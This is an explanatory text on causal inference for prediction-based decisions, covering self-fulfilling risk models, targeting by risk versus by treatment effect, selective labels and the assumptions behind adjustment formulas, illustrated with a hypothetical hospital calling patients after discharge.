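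A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that always ranks the survivor higher. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after release, because withdrawing an effective treatment from the patients with the worse outlook has widened the gap in survival between them and the other patients. Someone who monitored only the AUC would think the release had gone well.

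Some real scores have a similar purpose. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect treatment to be futile. Whether this harms anyone depends on whether that expectation is right, and we can't tell that from the score's accuracy.

Their theorem calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release, and harmful if some group does worse than under the old policy. It covers a simple setting:

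- The treatment, the outcome and the one recorded feature each have two possible values.
- The past policy treated everyone or no one.
- The new policy treats patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this picks out one of the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, and as long as neither outcome is certain in either group, a model is always self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and never self-fulfilling if treatment makes that outcome less likely in both. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so even excellent results in a validation study at another hospital don't guarantee that patients will benefit.

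Within this setting, one can work out whether the release did harm from the direction in which the AUC moved, if one also knows the past policy and whom the new policy treats:

| New policy treats | Past policy treated | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
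| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the last row. The first row describes the more familiar practice of giving a new treatment to patients at high risk. If the treatment works, fewer of them have the bad outcome, so their outcomes look more like those of other patients and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUC would lose a tool that helps its patients.

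Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under unusual conditions. They varied the size of the treatment effect and how much it differed between the two groups, and kept only cases in which treatment was beneficial on average. Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared at ordinary values and did not require a large difference in treatment effect between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

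The table is reliable only under the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 calls previously called nobody, and its risk model has an AUC of 0.75. If the nurses start calling group C, the AUC falls to 0.74. If they call group B instead, it rises to 0.77. Both policies help patients, but calling group B helps four times as many. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the hospital has three groups rather than two, and calling only the middle group is not a threshold on risk. The theorem's definition of harm is also fairly lenient. It counts calling group C as a benefit because this prevents 30 readmissions, although the same number of calls to group B could have prevented 120.

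Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on past data and is still calibrated after release, the release made no difference to outcomes. The proof rests on one equation, which holds in each group:

new outcome rate − old outcome rate = (new treatment rate − old treatment rate) × treatment effect

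The model's predictions match the old rates. They can also match the new rates only if the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment doesn't work for the group. If the hospital predicts from past records that 60% of group C will return and then calls everyone in the group, 57% return. The 3-point forecast error is the benefit of the calls.

This applies to models that predict outcomes under whatever care patients used to receive. A model of Y(0) could remain correct after release, because it predicts what happens to patients when nobody calls them. To check it, the hospital would have to leave some patients in group C without a call.

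### Reminders to students

Risk and effect might usually go together in practice, and then the choice between them would matter little. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) has some of the best data on this. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many miss their colleges' preferred date for doing so. The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science non-profit, ran two randomised trials of extra emails and text messages that reminded students of the deadline, offered help with the form and warned them that they might pay more for college if they didn't renew.

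The 2017 trial had 25,167 students at three community colleges, half of whom received the reminders. The reminders raised the share of students who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%. The 2018 trial had 40,638 students at five colleges, and the reminders raised the share by 12.1 points, from 38% to 50%.

The researchers then asked which students they should have reminded if they could have reminded only half. They used the 2017 data because that trial had the larger control group. Nobody put the targeting policies into practice, but the trial had assigned reminders at random, so each policy would have agreed with the actual assignment for about half of the students. Those students' results show how the policy would have done. The researchers evaluated each policy only on students whose data they had not used to build it.

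| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without one | less than a third |
| A random half | half |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a flexible model | 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a simple model based on baseline risk | 75% (95% interval 67% to 84%) |

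Reminding the students who seemed to need it most was considerably worse than picking students at random. Athey and colleagues think students who were unlikely to file were also hard to persuade, while a text message was enough for those already close to filing. For example, students who had dropped out by the spring responded less than those still enrolled.

The flexible model was a causal forest, a machine learning method for finding groups of people with different effects. Its estimates were noisy. The actual differences in effect were between 55% and 79% as large as the forest predicted, depending on the year, the data and the method of comparison. A forest is likely to do better when effects vary more than they did here, as it did in the paper's simulations.

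The best-performing policy combined a prediction of how likely each student was to file without a reminder with the assumption that a reminder multiplied every student's odds of filing by the same amount. Under that assumption, a reminder has the largest effect on students with a middling chance of filing without one. Adding the forest's estimates to this simple model gave about the same or slightly worse results.

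Prediction was therefore very useful, but only after the trial had shown how to use it. Reminding the students who were most likely to file would also have done fairly well, and would even have beaten the causal forest when the colleges could remind a large share of students. But before the trial, a college with only predictions would have had no good way of knowing whether to start with the students most likely to file, those least likely to, or those in between.

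### Hospitals, jobseekers and phone customers

Between January 2016 and May 2017, Kaiser Permanente introduced a programme similar to the example of the hospital with 1,000 calls, to prevent readmissions at its 21 hospitals in Northern California. At 6 a.m. on the day of a patient's planned discharge, software calculates the patient's risk of readmission or death within 30 days. Patients with a risk of at least 25% get a phone call within two days, an appointment with their own doctor and weekly calls for a month. Those with a risk of at least 45% get more frequent calls. Patients below 25% receive usual care.

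An earlier analysis linked the programme, which targeted patients by risk, to about 1,200 fewer readmissions and 300 fewer deaths a year. But the programme seemed somewhat less effective for the patients at highest risk. Marafino and colleagues then fitted a causal forest to records of about 1.5 million hospital stays from before and after the programme began. They estimate that choosing patients by effect could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions as choosing them by risk.

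This is about the same ratio as in the invented hospital, but the evidence is weaker than that from the student trials. Kaiser did not assign patients at random, so the comparison assumes that patients from before and after the change who had the same recorded features were alike in every other way that mattered. Because the programme's rule left patients below 25% with usual care, there is also little direct evidence of how they would respond to the calls. Marafino and colleagues calculated the gain from these records and did not try the new policy on patients.

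A scheme for unemployed Americans shows that better predictions don't necessarily help. It scores people by how long they are likely to claim benefits and requires those with high scores to attend employment and training services. A 2003 study by Black and colleagues, discussed by Liu and colleagues, used a model that predicted the length of claims better than earlier models in other states. But the predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. It might still be right to help people with long predicted claims first because they are the worst off, but officials can't assume that these people will gain the most.

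Phone companies face the same choice when they try to keep customers who might leave. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza in which targeting customers by their predicted chance of leaving did considerably worse than targeting them by estimated effects. They also cite Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), who compare "high-risk" and "high-benefit" approaches to treating high blood pressure.

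An earlier experiment shows that an attempt to keep customers can drive them away. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher worked with a South American mobile phone company to randomly assign 64,147 customers either to a control group of 10,058 or to a group that the company phoned to recommend a more expensive plan. Based on their past use, all of these customers would have saved money on such a plan, and the company offered extra credit to those who switched.

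Only 828 of the 54,089 customers in the treatment group accepted. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the treatment group left the company, compared with 6.4% of the control group, so the campaign drove away nearly 2,000 customers. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the phone calls broke customers' habit of staying put and drew attention to how much they had been overspending. They expected the second effect to be strongest among customers who were already likely to leave. If so, a company that used a risk score to choose whom to phone would drive away even more customers.

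This experiment tested a real campaign on customers, so its result is more direct than the calculations from the student trials. But it compared phoning customers with leaving them alone and did not compare ways of ranking them. The jobseeker pilot came closer to a direct test of targeting by estimated effect, but caseworkers ignored the recommendations, so it mostly showed that people have to follow a policy for it to work.

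### Several possible actions

A risk score also doesn't show which kind of help would work when the operator can choose between several. Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout may be an example. The study that found weak effects or none looked at the system in real use, though without randomisation. Its result doesn't show that the predictions were wrong, since a school could know exactly which students will drop out and still not know how to help them.

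*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a mathematical model. In a simple case, 16 college students each need enough money and enough maths to stay enrolled. A quarter lack money and, independently, a quarter lack maths. So 9 students have neither problem, 3 lack only money, 3 lack only maths and 1 lacks both.

A perfect prediction would identify the 7 students who are going to leave, but not their reasons. If the college can fix only one problem per student and tutors all 7 in maths, it keeps 3 of them. If an official instead asked everyone whether they are short of money, 4 students would say yes, and giving them financial aid would also keep 3. The question about money predicts who will leave less well, since it misses the students whose only problem is maths, but using it keeps as many students with 4 interventions instead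 of 7.

The paper proves that, for factors that are either present or absent, predicting the outcome is the best basis for action only when there is a single decisive action. The planner in the model already knows how money and maths determine whether students stay, so even a complete understanding of the causes isn't enough to make outcome prediction the right basis for action.

### When effects are hard to estimate

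An operator may agree that effect is the right criterion but have too little data to rank patients by it. Baseline risk can be estimated from untreated patients alone, but estimating an effect also requires treated patients, and the sampling errors of the two groups add up.

Suppose the hospital ran a small trial with 50 called and 50 uncalled patients in each group. By chance alone, calls would seem to help group C more than group B about a quarter of the time. The trial would still be worth using, because a hospital that chose between B and C by its results would prevent about 98 readmissions on average, while one that always chose C for its higher risk would prevent 30. Noise is a better reason to rank by risk if high-risk patients do gain more, because a risk score then gives the right order with much less data.

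Last year's records contain more patients than a small trial would, but calls to group B look harmful in them because the nurses preferred to call frail patients. A hospital that believed this would rank group B last and call group C, as it would with a risk score. It would prevent 30 readmissions instead of 120. To do better, it needs to know why the nurses called the patients they did.

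## Stating the causal assumptions and deriving what the data can show

In the earlier example, last year's nurses favoured frail patients, which made calls to group B look slightly harmful. Suppose instead that frailty is less common in group B but matters more.

| Group B | Patients | Readmission without a call | Readmission with a call | Share whom nurses called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 400 | 60% | 39% | 80% |
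| Robust | 600 | 10% | 4% | 10% |

The rates still average 30% without a call and 18% with one, so a call lowers readmission by 12 percentage points. But the nurses called 320 frail patients and only 60 robust ones. Of these 380 patients, about 127 came back, or 33.5%. Of the 620 they didn't call, 102 came back, or 16.5%. In the raw records, calls seem to raise readmission by 17 points, even though they help both frail and robust patients.

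Similar reversals occur in real models. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that uses the records of more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues think confounding is the most likely explanation. For example, past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, may have led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk. A doctor who used the two predictions to decide on treatment might take the patient off a useful drug.

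The hospital can correct its own mistake only by assuming something about how the nurses chose.

### Drawing the assumptions as a graph

A causal diagram of group B needs three arrows: frailty → call, frailty → readmission, and call → readmission. Drawing an arrow assumes very little, because the effect could be zero. The stronger assumptions are in what the hospital leaves out. This diagram has no other common cause of calls and readmission, so the hospital is assuming, for example, that nurses didn't also favour patients who live alone and are more likely to return for that reason.

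Two routes link calls to readmission in the graph. One is the effect of the call. The other runs backwards from the call to frailty and then forwards to readmission, which makes the raw comparison misleading. Comparing called and uncalled patients who are equally frail closes this second route and leaves only the effect of the call.

Adjusting for some variables in the files makes the answer worse. Suppose calls work by persuading patients to see their own doctor. An analyst who compared called and uncalled patients only among those who had seen their doctor would miss most of the benefit, because seeing the doctor is a mediator, a variable on the path from the action to the outcome.

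In a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, smokers seemed less likely than non-smokers to die of covid-19. Van Geloven and colleagues suspect this was because the model adjusted for a mediator, respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. The original researchers warned against a causal reading, but policymakers at first took smoking to be protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

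Selecting cases can also create a link between two things that don't affect each other. This happens when both influence a third variable, called a collider, and the data include only some of its values. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a covid-19 app that attracts people who exercise little and people with symptoms. Active people have less reason to use the app unless they feel ill, so exercise would appear to be linked to infection among its users.

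In potential outcomes notation, the hospital's graph corresponds to the statement that Y(0) and Y(1) are independent of D among patients with the same X, where X now means frailty within group B. Kern and colleagues note that researchers often regard the two notations as essentially equivalent. As Imbens (2019) discusses in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, graphs make it easier to see which variables to adjust for, while much work in economics is closer to the potential outcomes approach.

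Dawid adds a node to the graph for the regime, meaning who sets the action. In the hospital example, it would have three values: the hospital makes sure the patient gets a call, it makes sure she doesn't, or the nurses decide as they did last year. This node has an arrow to the call but none to frailty or readmission. Leaving out the arrow to readmission means that equally frail patients who get a call have the same chance of readmission whether a nurse or a new policy chose them. The extra node makes the link between the old records and the new decision explicit. Dawid warns against treating the arrows as anything more than such statements of independence.

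### The four assumptions in a real decision process

| Assumption | Formal statement | Meaning for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0) | Last year's calls were the same action as the calls it now plans |
| Unconfoundedness | Y(0) and Y(1) are independent of D, given X | Among equally frail patients, nurses didn't favour those more likely to return |
| Overlap | 0 < P(D = 1, given X = x) < 1 for every x | Frail and robust patients all had some chance of a call and some chance of none |
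| No interference | One patient's Y(0) and Y(1) don't depend on another's D | Calling one patient doesn't change whether another returns |

The consistency assumption fails if one label covers different actions. For example, if last year's "calls" included both voicemail messages and half-hour conversations about medication, their results won't match those of a new programme that only leaves voicemails.

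The analysis also assumes that the outcome may depend on the decision, but not on whether a person made it alone or with the help of software. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, calls this the "single-blind" assumption. It could easily fail in the hospital, because a nurse who phones a man because he looked unwell may ask better questions than one who is working through a list.

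Unconfoundedness means that, among equally frail patients, the nurses' choice of whom to call is unrelated to the patients' potential outcomes. Calls and readmission will still be related whenever calls work. Hernán and Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), compare potential outcomes to a person's genes. Both exist before anyone assigns a treatment, so a lottery would be unrelated to either. A trial can also use coins with different odds for different kinds of patient. Under unconfoundedness, the nurses chose as if they had flipped one coin that came up "call" 80% of the time for frail patients and another that did so 10% of the time for robust ones. The assumption fails if the nurses reacted to something else that predicts readmission. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge's or care worker's impression of a person's demeanour, which the data may not include.

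Overlap can fail where unconfoundedness is most secure. If a rule had required nurses to call every frail patient and nobody else, frailty would completely explain their choices. But the records would contain no frail patients who weren't called, so nobody could learn from them how such patients fare without a call. Recording more features creates a milder form of the same conflict. It makes the records more likely to contain everything the nurses reacted to, but it also divides patients into smaller groups, some of which the nurses always or never called.

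Interference arises when cases compete or mix. If called patients take a clinic's last appointments, other patients may do worse than if the nurses had called nobody, and the effect of 380 calls may not carry over to 1,000. Kern and colleagues' traffic signals almost certainly interfere, because the timing at one junction changes the queue at the next. An analyst could treat the whole road network as a single case, but would have far fewer cases to learn from.

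### Deriving the adjustment formula

The hospital wants to know E[Y(1)], the average outcome if nurses called everyone in group B. Let P(x) be the share of patients with features x, and let E[Y | X = x, D = 1] be the average recorded outcome among the called patients with those features. The sum Σ runs over all values of x.

1. E[Y(1)] = Σ P(x) × E[Y(1) | X = x], because an overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size.
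2. = Σ P(x) × E[Y(1) | X = x, D = 1], by unconfoundedness. Among equally frail patients, those whom nurses called have the same average Y(1) as all the others. Overlap ensures that there are such patients for every x.
3. = Σ P(x) × E[Y | X = x, D = 1], by consistency, because the recorded outcome of a called patient is Y(1).

The derivation assumes no interference from the start, because otherwise Y(1) would have no single value for each patient. The hospital can calculate every term in the last line, the adjustment formula. If every patient gets a call, the formula gives a readmission rate of 0.4 × 39% + 0.6 × 4% = 18%. If no patient gets a call, the same steps give 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, so calls lower the readmission rate by 12 percentage points.

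The raw comparison used the same four readmission rates with the wrong weights. Frail patients make up 40% of group B, but they were 84% of the patients nurses called and 13% of those nurses didn't call.

The inverse-probability form gives the same answer using the propensity score e(x), the probability that nurses called a patient with features x. This probability is 80% for frail patients and 10% for robust ones.

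1. E[D × Y / e(X)] = Σ P(x) × E[D × Y | X = x] / e(x), because e(x) is the same for everyone with features x.
2. = Σ P(x) × e(x) × E[Y | X = x, D = 1] / e(x), because D × Y is zero for uncalled patients, so only the share e(x) contributes.
3. = Σ P(x) × E[Y | X = x, D = 1], because e(x) cancels out.

This is the adjustment formula again, so it equals E[Y(1)] under the same assumptions. Each frail patient who is called counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each robust patient who is called counts as 1 / 0.1 = 10. On average, 124.8 of these frail patients and 2.4 of these robust patients return. After weighting, they count as 156 and 24, for a total of 180 out of 1,000. For patients who are not called, the weights are 1 / (1 − e(x)), and the weighted total is 300.

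The adjustment formula requires a good model of the outcomes, and the weights require a good model of past decisions. With real data, either model can be wrong. For instance, one more readmission among the 60 robust patients who received a call would raise the weighted estimate by a percentage point.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose nobody recorded frailty. The hospital knows only that 33.5% of called patients and 16.5% of uncalled patients in group B came back. At least two explanations fit these records. In one, calls help and nurses mostly called frail patients, as before. In the other, nurses chose 380 patients at random, and the calls worry people into returning to hospital.

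| Readmission rate in group B | World where calls help | World where calls harm |
|---|---|---|
| Called patients, as recorded | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Uncalled patients, as recorded | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Called patients, had nobody called them | 52.1% | 16.5% |
| Uncalled patients, had a nurse called them | 8.5% | 33.5% |
| Everyone with a call | 18% | 33.5% |
| Everyone without a call | 30% | 16.5% |
| Effect of a call | 12 points fewer | 17 points more |

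Calling all of group B would prevent 120 readmissions in the first world and cause 170 in the second. The two worlds differ only in outcomes that nobody observed, so the hospital must make an assumption to choose between them, however many records it has.

The records rule out some answers without any assumption about how the nurses chose whom to call. If the nurses called everyone, the 127 called patients who returned would still return, and each of the 620 patients they didn't call might or might not, so there would be between 127 and 747 readmissions. If they called nobody, there would be between 102 and 482. The effect of a call on the readmission rate therefore lies between a drop of about 35 percentage points and a rise of about 65. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so it can't show whether a call helps on average.

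Recording frailty would solve the problem in this example, but someone could then construct a new pair of worlds. For instance, nurses might have preferred to call frail patients who had family at home and were less likely to return anyway. At some point the hospital has to assume that whatever it hasn't recorded doesn't matter.

Hernán and Robins make the same point with an invented group of 20 heart patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died, and of the 7 who didn't, 3 died. A complete table of potential outcomes shows that 10 of the 20 would have died if all had received transplants and 10 would have died if none had, so transplants had no average effect. Without that table, researchers generally can't determine whether the treated and untreated patients were comparable.

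### Outcomes recorded only for some decisions

In the hospital, every patient has a recorded outcome under one action or the other. Other decisions leave no useful outcome. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court can see whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released him. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this problem its name.

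Medical researchers had studied a closely related problem, called verification bias, for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test. Similarly, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) reports that doctors' treatment decisions after a cardiac arrest determine whose recovery anyone can observe.

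D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. He could easily check the cases in which software rejected applicants whom the loan officers had approved, because the company knew who had repaid. But he had no repayment data for applicants whom the software would have approved and the officers had refused.

Suppose the officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them defaulted, which is 10%. The software would approve 650. The officers approved 550 of these, of whom 44 defaulted. They refused the other 100, so we don't know how many of those would have defaulted. The software's default rate could therefore be anything from 44 in 650 (7%), if none of the 100 would have defaulted, to 144 in 650 (22%), if all of them would have.

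Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that if a trial randomly assigns cases to people with or without AI assistance, an analyst can work out how much the assistance changes the quality of their decisions. In a lending trial, nobody learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid, but random assignment makes the expected number of good borrowers the same in both groups. If loan officers with the software approve 20 more good borrowers than officers without it, they must also refuse 20 fewer. For software that decides alone, the trial still gives only a range of possible values for decision quality.

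*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections that give more weight to accepted cases resembling refused ones often fail to fix selective labels, even if the files contain everything the experts saw. When experts always refuse a certain kind of applicant, there are no accepted cases of that kind to reweight, so overlap fails. The paper proposes using the experts' consistency to make up for some of the missing outcomes, which is reasonable as long as the experts are usually right when they agree.

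Retraining a model on the cases it accepted can make it worse. In a toy example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of case, and all the accepted cases have the same good outcome. Retraining on them pushes the model's one parameter to the highest value allowed, because nothing in the data would lower it.

The experts often also knew things the files don't contain. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), point out that borrowers, like judges, act on unrecorded information, since they decide whether to accept a loan partly for private reasons. Their method gives a range instead of a single number. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer only by assuming overlap and that chance determines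 which outcomes are missing among cases with the same recorded features.

### What a plain risk score assumes

The unstated assumptions behind a plain risk score depend on how its developer handles past treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe three common approaches. If the hospital's files omit frailty, all three give the wrong estimate of group B's true baseline risk, which is 30%.

| What the developer does about last year's calls | Predicted risk in group B | When this would equal the risk without a call |
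|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 22.9% | If calls had no effect |
| Uses only patients whom nobody called | 16.5% | If the nurses' choices were unrelated to risk |
| Includes the call as a predictor and sets it to "no" | 16.5% | If the nurses' choices were unrelated to risk |

If the files include frailty, a developer who uses only uncalled patients gets the right answers, 60% for frail patients and 10% for robust ones. A developer who ignores the calls still gets 43% for frail patients, because most of them had the help of a call.

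A score that ignores treatment can be a meaningful forecast of what happens under current care, but acting on it changes that care. For example, researchers built a model to predict death from pneumonia so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done well in the past because they had often received intensive hospital care.

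British doctors use a score called QRISK3 to decide who should take statins to prevent heart disease. The score does not account for some people starting statins during the study used to develop it, so it may rate a patient as low-risk because similar people later took the drug.

Other developers study only treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of ECMO, a machine that temporarily takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Even a perfect estimate from such data would not include patients' risk without the machine.

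### Counterfactual risk assessments

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose predicting baseline risk directly and stating the assumptions this requires. Their derivation has two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, D = 0] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

The first equality follows from unconfoundedness and the second from consistency. A developer can therefore use any ordinary prediction method on the cases that received no intervention. Overlap only has to hold in one direction, meaning that each kind of case needs some chance of receiving no intervention but doesn't need a chance of receiving one.

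The researchers tried this on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide after each call whether to investigate the family. The outcome was whether someone contacted the hotline about the child again within six months. An earlier model had predicted whether the county would place a child outside the home, but this outcome is available only for families under investigation, so it can't be used to identify the risk a child would face without an investigation.

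Coston and colleagues give reasons for their assumptions. Investigating one family probably doesn't affect another, and they treated all the children in a family as having received the same decision. They also had over 1,000 features for each call, covering most of the information that staff use to decide. They admit that nobody can test whether the records cover everything relevant.

They compared their counterfactual model with an ordinary one trained on all the cases. The ordinary model seemed better at predicting recorded outcomes. But when they tested both models against estimates of what would have happened to each family without an investigation, the counterfactual model was better, and the ordinary one underestimated the risk.

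A separate simulation used 100,000 artificial cases in which the true outcome under both actions was known. Testing against recorded outcomes again favoured the ordinary model, although the counterfactual model was better. So an ordinary test can pick the wrong model, but the simulation can't show that this happened in Allegheny County. The estimates for the county depend on the same unconfoundedness assumption as the model, and both could be wrong if staff relied on information missing from the files.

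The best evidence that doesn't rely on this assumption comes from later decisions by social workers, who should generally place the children at greatest risk outside the home. In predicting these placements, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, roughly the current share, the ordinary model would have missed nearly half of the children later placed outside the home, and the counterfactual model would have missed 27%.

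The ordinary model probably did badly because investigations and services had helped many of these families, so it learned to treat similar families as safe. This check assumes that social workers judge risk well, and a model could also do well on it by reproducing their prejudices. An AUC of 0.62 is also modest, but a screening tool that ranks the most serious cases no better than chance would be hard to defend.

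The same mistake can affect fairness checks. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who gets tutoring passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will seem to raise more false alarms about boys than about girls, because some of the boys it flagged got tutoring and passed.

Correcting for such apparent unfairness can create real unfairness. In the simulated data, both groups began with an average error of 0.50 for people who would have a bad outcome without help. A standard method for equalising errors on recorded outcomes raised this error to 0.58 for the group that had received more help in the past and to 0.64 for the group that had received less.

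### Experts' choices, logged policies and sequences of decisions

How believable the assumptions are depends a great deal on who or what made the past decisions.

| Where the data come from | Unconfoundedness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' past choices | Requires knowing what the experts reacted to | Fails where experts always agree |
| A known policy with a log | Holds if the policy used only recorded information | Holds only where the policy left something to chance |
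| A known policy that acts repeatedly | Holds at each step if the log contains the history the policy used | Gets harder to satisfy as the sequence grows |

Most of the examples so far involve experts' choices. Kern and colleagues warn that governments may have very large administrative datasets, but that developers can rarely use them to recover the subtle rules that caseworkers followed.

A logged policy can avoid this problem. Suppose software had chosen which patients to call last year by lottery, with an 80% chance of a call for frail patients and 10% for robust ones, and had stored each patient's probability. The hospital could then recover the 12-point reduction even if its files no longer recorded frailty, because the inverse-probability formula uses only the stored probabilities, the decisions and the outcomes. But if the nurses could overrule the lottery, the stored probabilities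 would no longer be the actual chances of a call, and the hospital would again need to know why the nurses overruled it.

According to Kern and colleagues, identification is often naturally satisfied in reinforcement learning, where software learns from the results of a series of actions, because a known policy chooses each action. They add that identification becomes harder when the system observes only part of the situation.

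Suppose a hospital decides each week whether to phone each patient, and is more likely to phone again if the patient felt ill the week before. Illness between the first and second calls is a confounder for the second call, but it may also be a mediator for the first, since a good first call might have prevented it. Ignoring the illness will therefore bias the estimate of the second call's effect, while comparing only patients who felt equally ill will miss some of the first call's benefit. An analyst can avoid both errors by weighting each patient by one divided by the product of the probabilities of the actions taken, each given the patient's history up to that point.

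These products shrink quickly. If the software flips a fair coin every week for ten weeks, the chance that a patient gets all ten calls is 1 in 1,024. The hospital would have to learn what ten calls do from about one patient in group B.

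## Testing and defending the assumptions

The four assumptions behind the adjustment formula are harder to defend than to state. The good reasons one can give a sceptical colleague for believing them depend mostly on how the past decisions were made.

### Grounds for believing an assumption

| Ground | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Unconfoundedness and overlap | Consistency, interference and people who don't take up the offer |
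| A known assignment rule | Unconfoundedness, if the files contain everything the rule used | Overlap, unless chance played a part |
| A natural experiment | Unconfoundedness for the people whom the event affected | Whether the event changed anything else |
| Expert knowledge | Unconfoundedness, if the experts' account is complete | Whether the account is complete |

Randomisation is the best ground for a causal assumption because a coin toss has no connection to frailty or any other unrecorded factor. Suppose the hospital tossed a coin for each of the 1,000 patients in group B and called half of them. About 90 of the 500 called patients and 150 of the others would return. The estimated reduction in the return rate would be 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 17 points.

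Kern and colleagues point out that developers rarely have randomised data for high-stakes decisions, because randomising can be impractical or unethical. The hospital's case is easier than most because two-thirds of its patients will go without a call anyway. Until the nurses know which patients benefit from calls, a lottery seems a fair way to choose who gets one.

A known assignment rule may not be random. Kaiser Permanente's software assigned patients to a programme of extra help if their predicted risk was at least 25%, so there was no overlap in risk between patients who got the help and those who didn't. But patients at 24% and 26% are nearly alike. If readmissions drop suddenly at 25%, the programme is probably the reason, as long as no other service starts at the same risk. This comparison can't measure the programme's effect on patients at 60%.

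In a natural experiment, an accident or an administrative quirk determines who gets the intervention. Kern and colleagues mention temporary malfunctions and policies that reach some regions before others. Suppose the hospital's phone line failed for a while last year. In normal weeks, nurses called 38% of group B, and 22.9% of the whole group returned. During the failure they called nobody, and 30% returned. The 7.1-point difference comes entirely from the 38% whom nurses would have called, so a call lowers those patients' readmission rate by 7.1 / 0.38, or about 19 points.

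That answer is correct, but for a different question, because the nurses mostly called frail patients, who benefit more than the group as a whole. The failure would also have to last a long time, since Group B has only about 19 patients a week, far too few to measure a 7-point difference. If the same fault stopped patients from phoning their own doctors, the comparison would overstate the benefit of the nurses' calls.

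Most systems have to rely on expert knowledge of how people made past decisions. A hospital could show nurses two patients with identical files, only one of whom got a call, and ask why. This would probably reveal more than asking whether the files contain everything relevant. If a nurse says one man's wife had just died, the hospital has found a possible confounder. If she says her shift ended at five, it has found the kind of accidental variation that makes a comparison possible.

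A language model could help with this by drafting a causal graph or listing possible confounders. It was trained on a lot of writing about hospital readmission, so it might well suggest frailty or living alone. But that writing doesn't describe how these nurses chose, and a cause that looks plausible in the drafted graph isn't evidence that the effect is real or that the graph is complete. The suggestions are most useful as questions to ask the nurses.

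### Checking the assumptions against the records

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph can give it testable implications. The graph of frailty, calls and readmission has an arrow between every pair of variables, so no records could contradict it. Suppose the hospital adds the day of discharge, because nurses have less time for calls at weekends. The hospital draws an arrow from the day to the call, but none between the day and frailty or readmission. The graph now implies that frailty is equally common among weekday and weekend discharges, and that among equally frail patients who got a call, those discharged at the weekend are no more likely to return.

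Comparing weekend with weekday calls can reveal a hidden confounder. Weekend nurses may have time to call only the patients who looked very unwell, and the files don't record how patients looked. The patients they call would then be sicker than equally frail patients called on weekdays, and more of them would return. The same pattern would appear if patients discharged at weekends had less support at home, so the check can show that the graph has an error but can't identify it.

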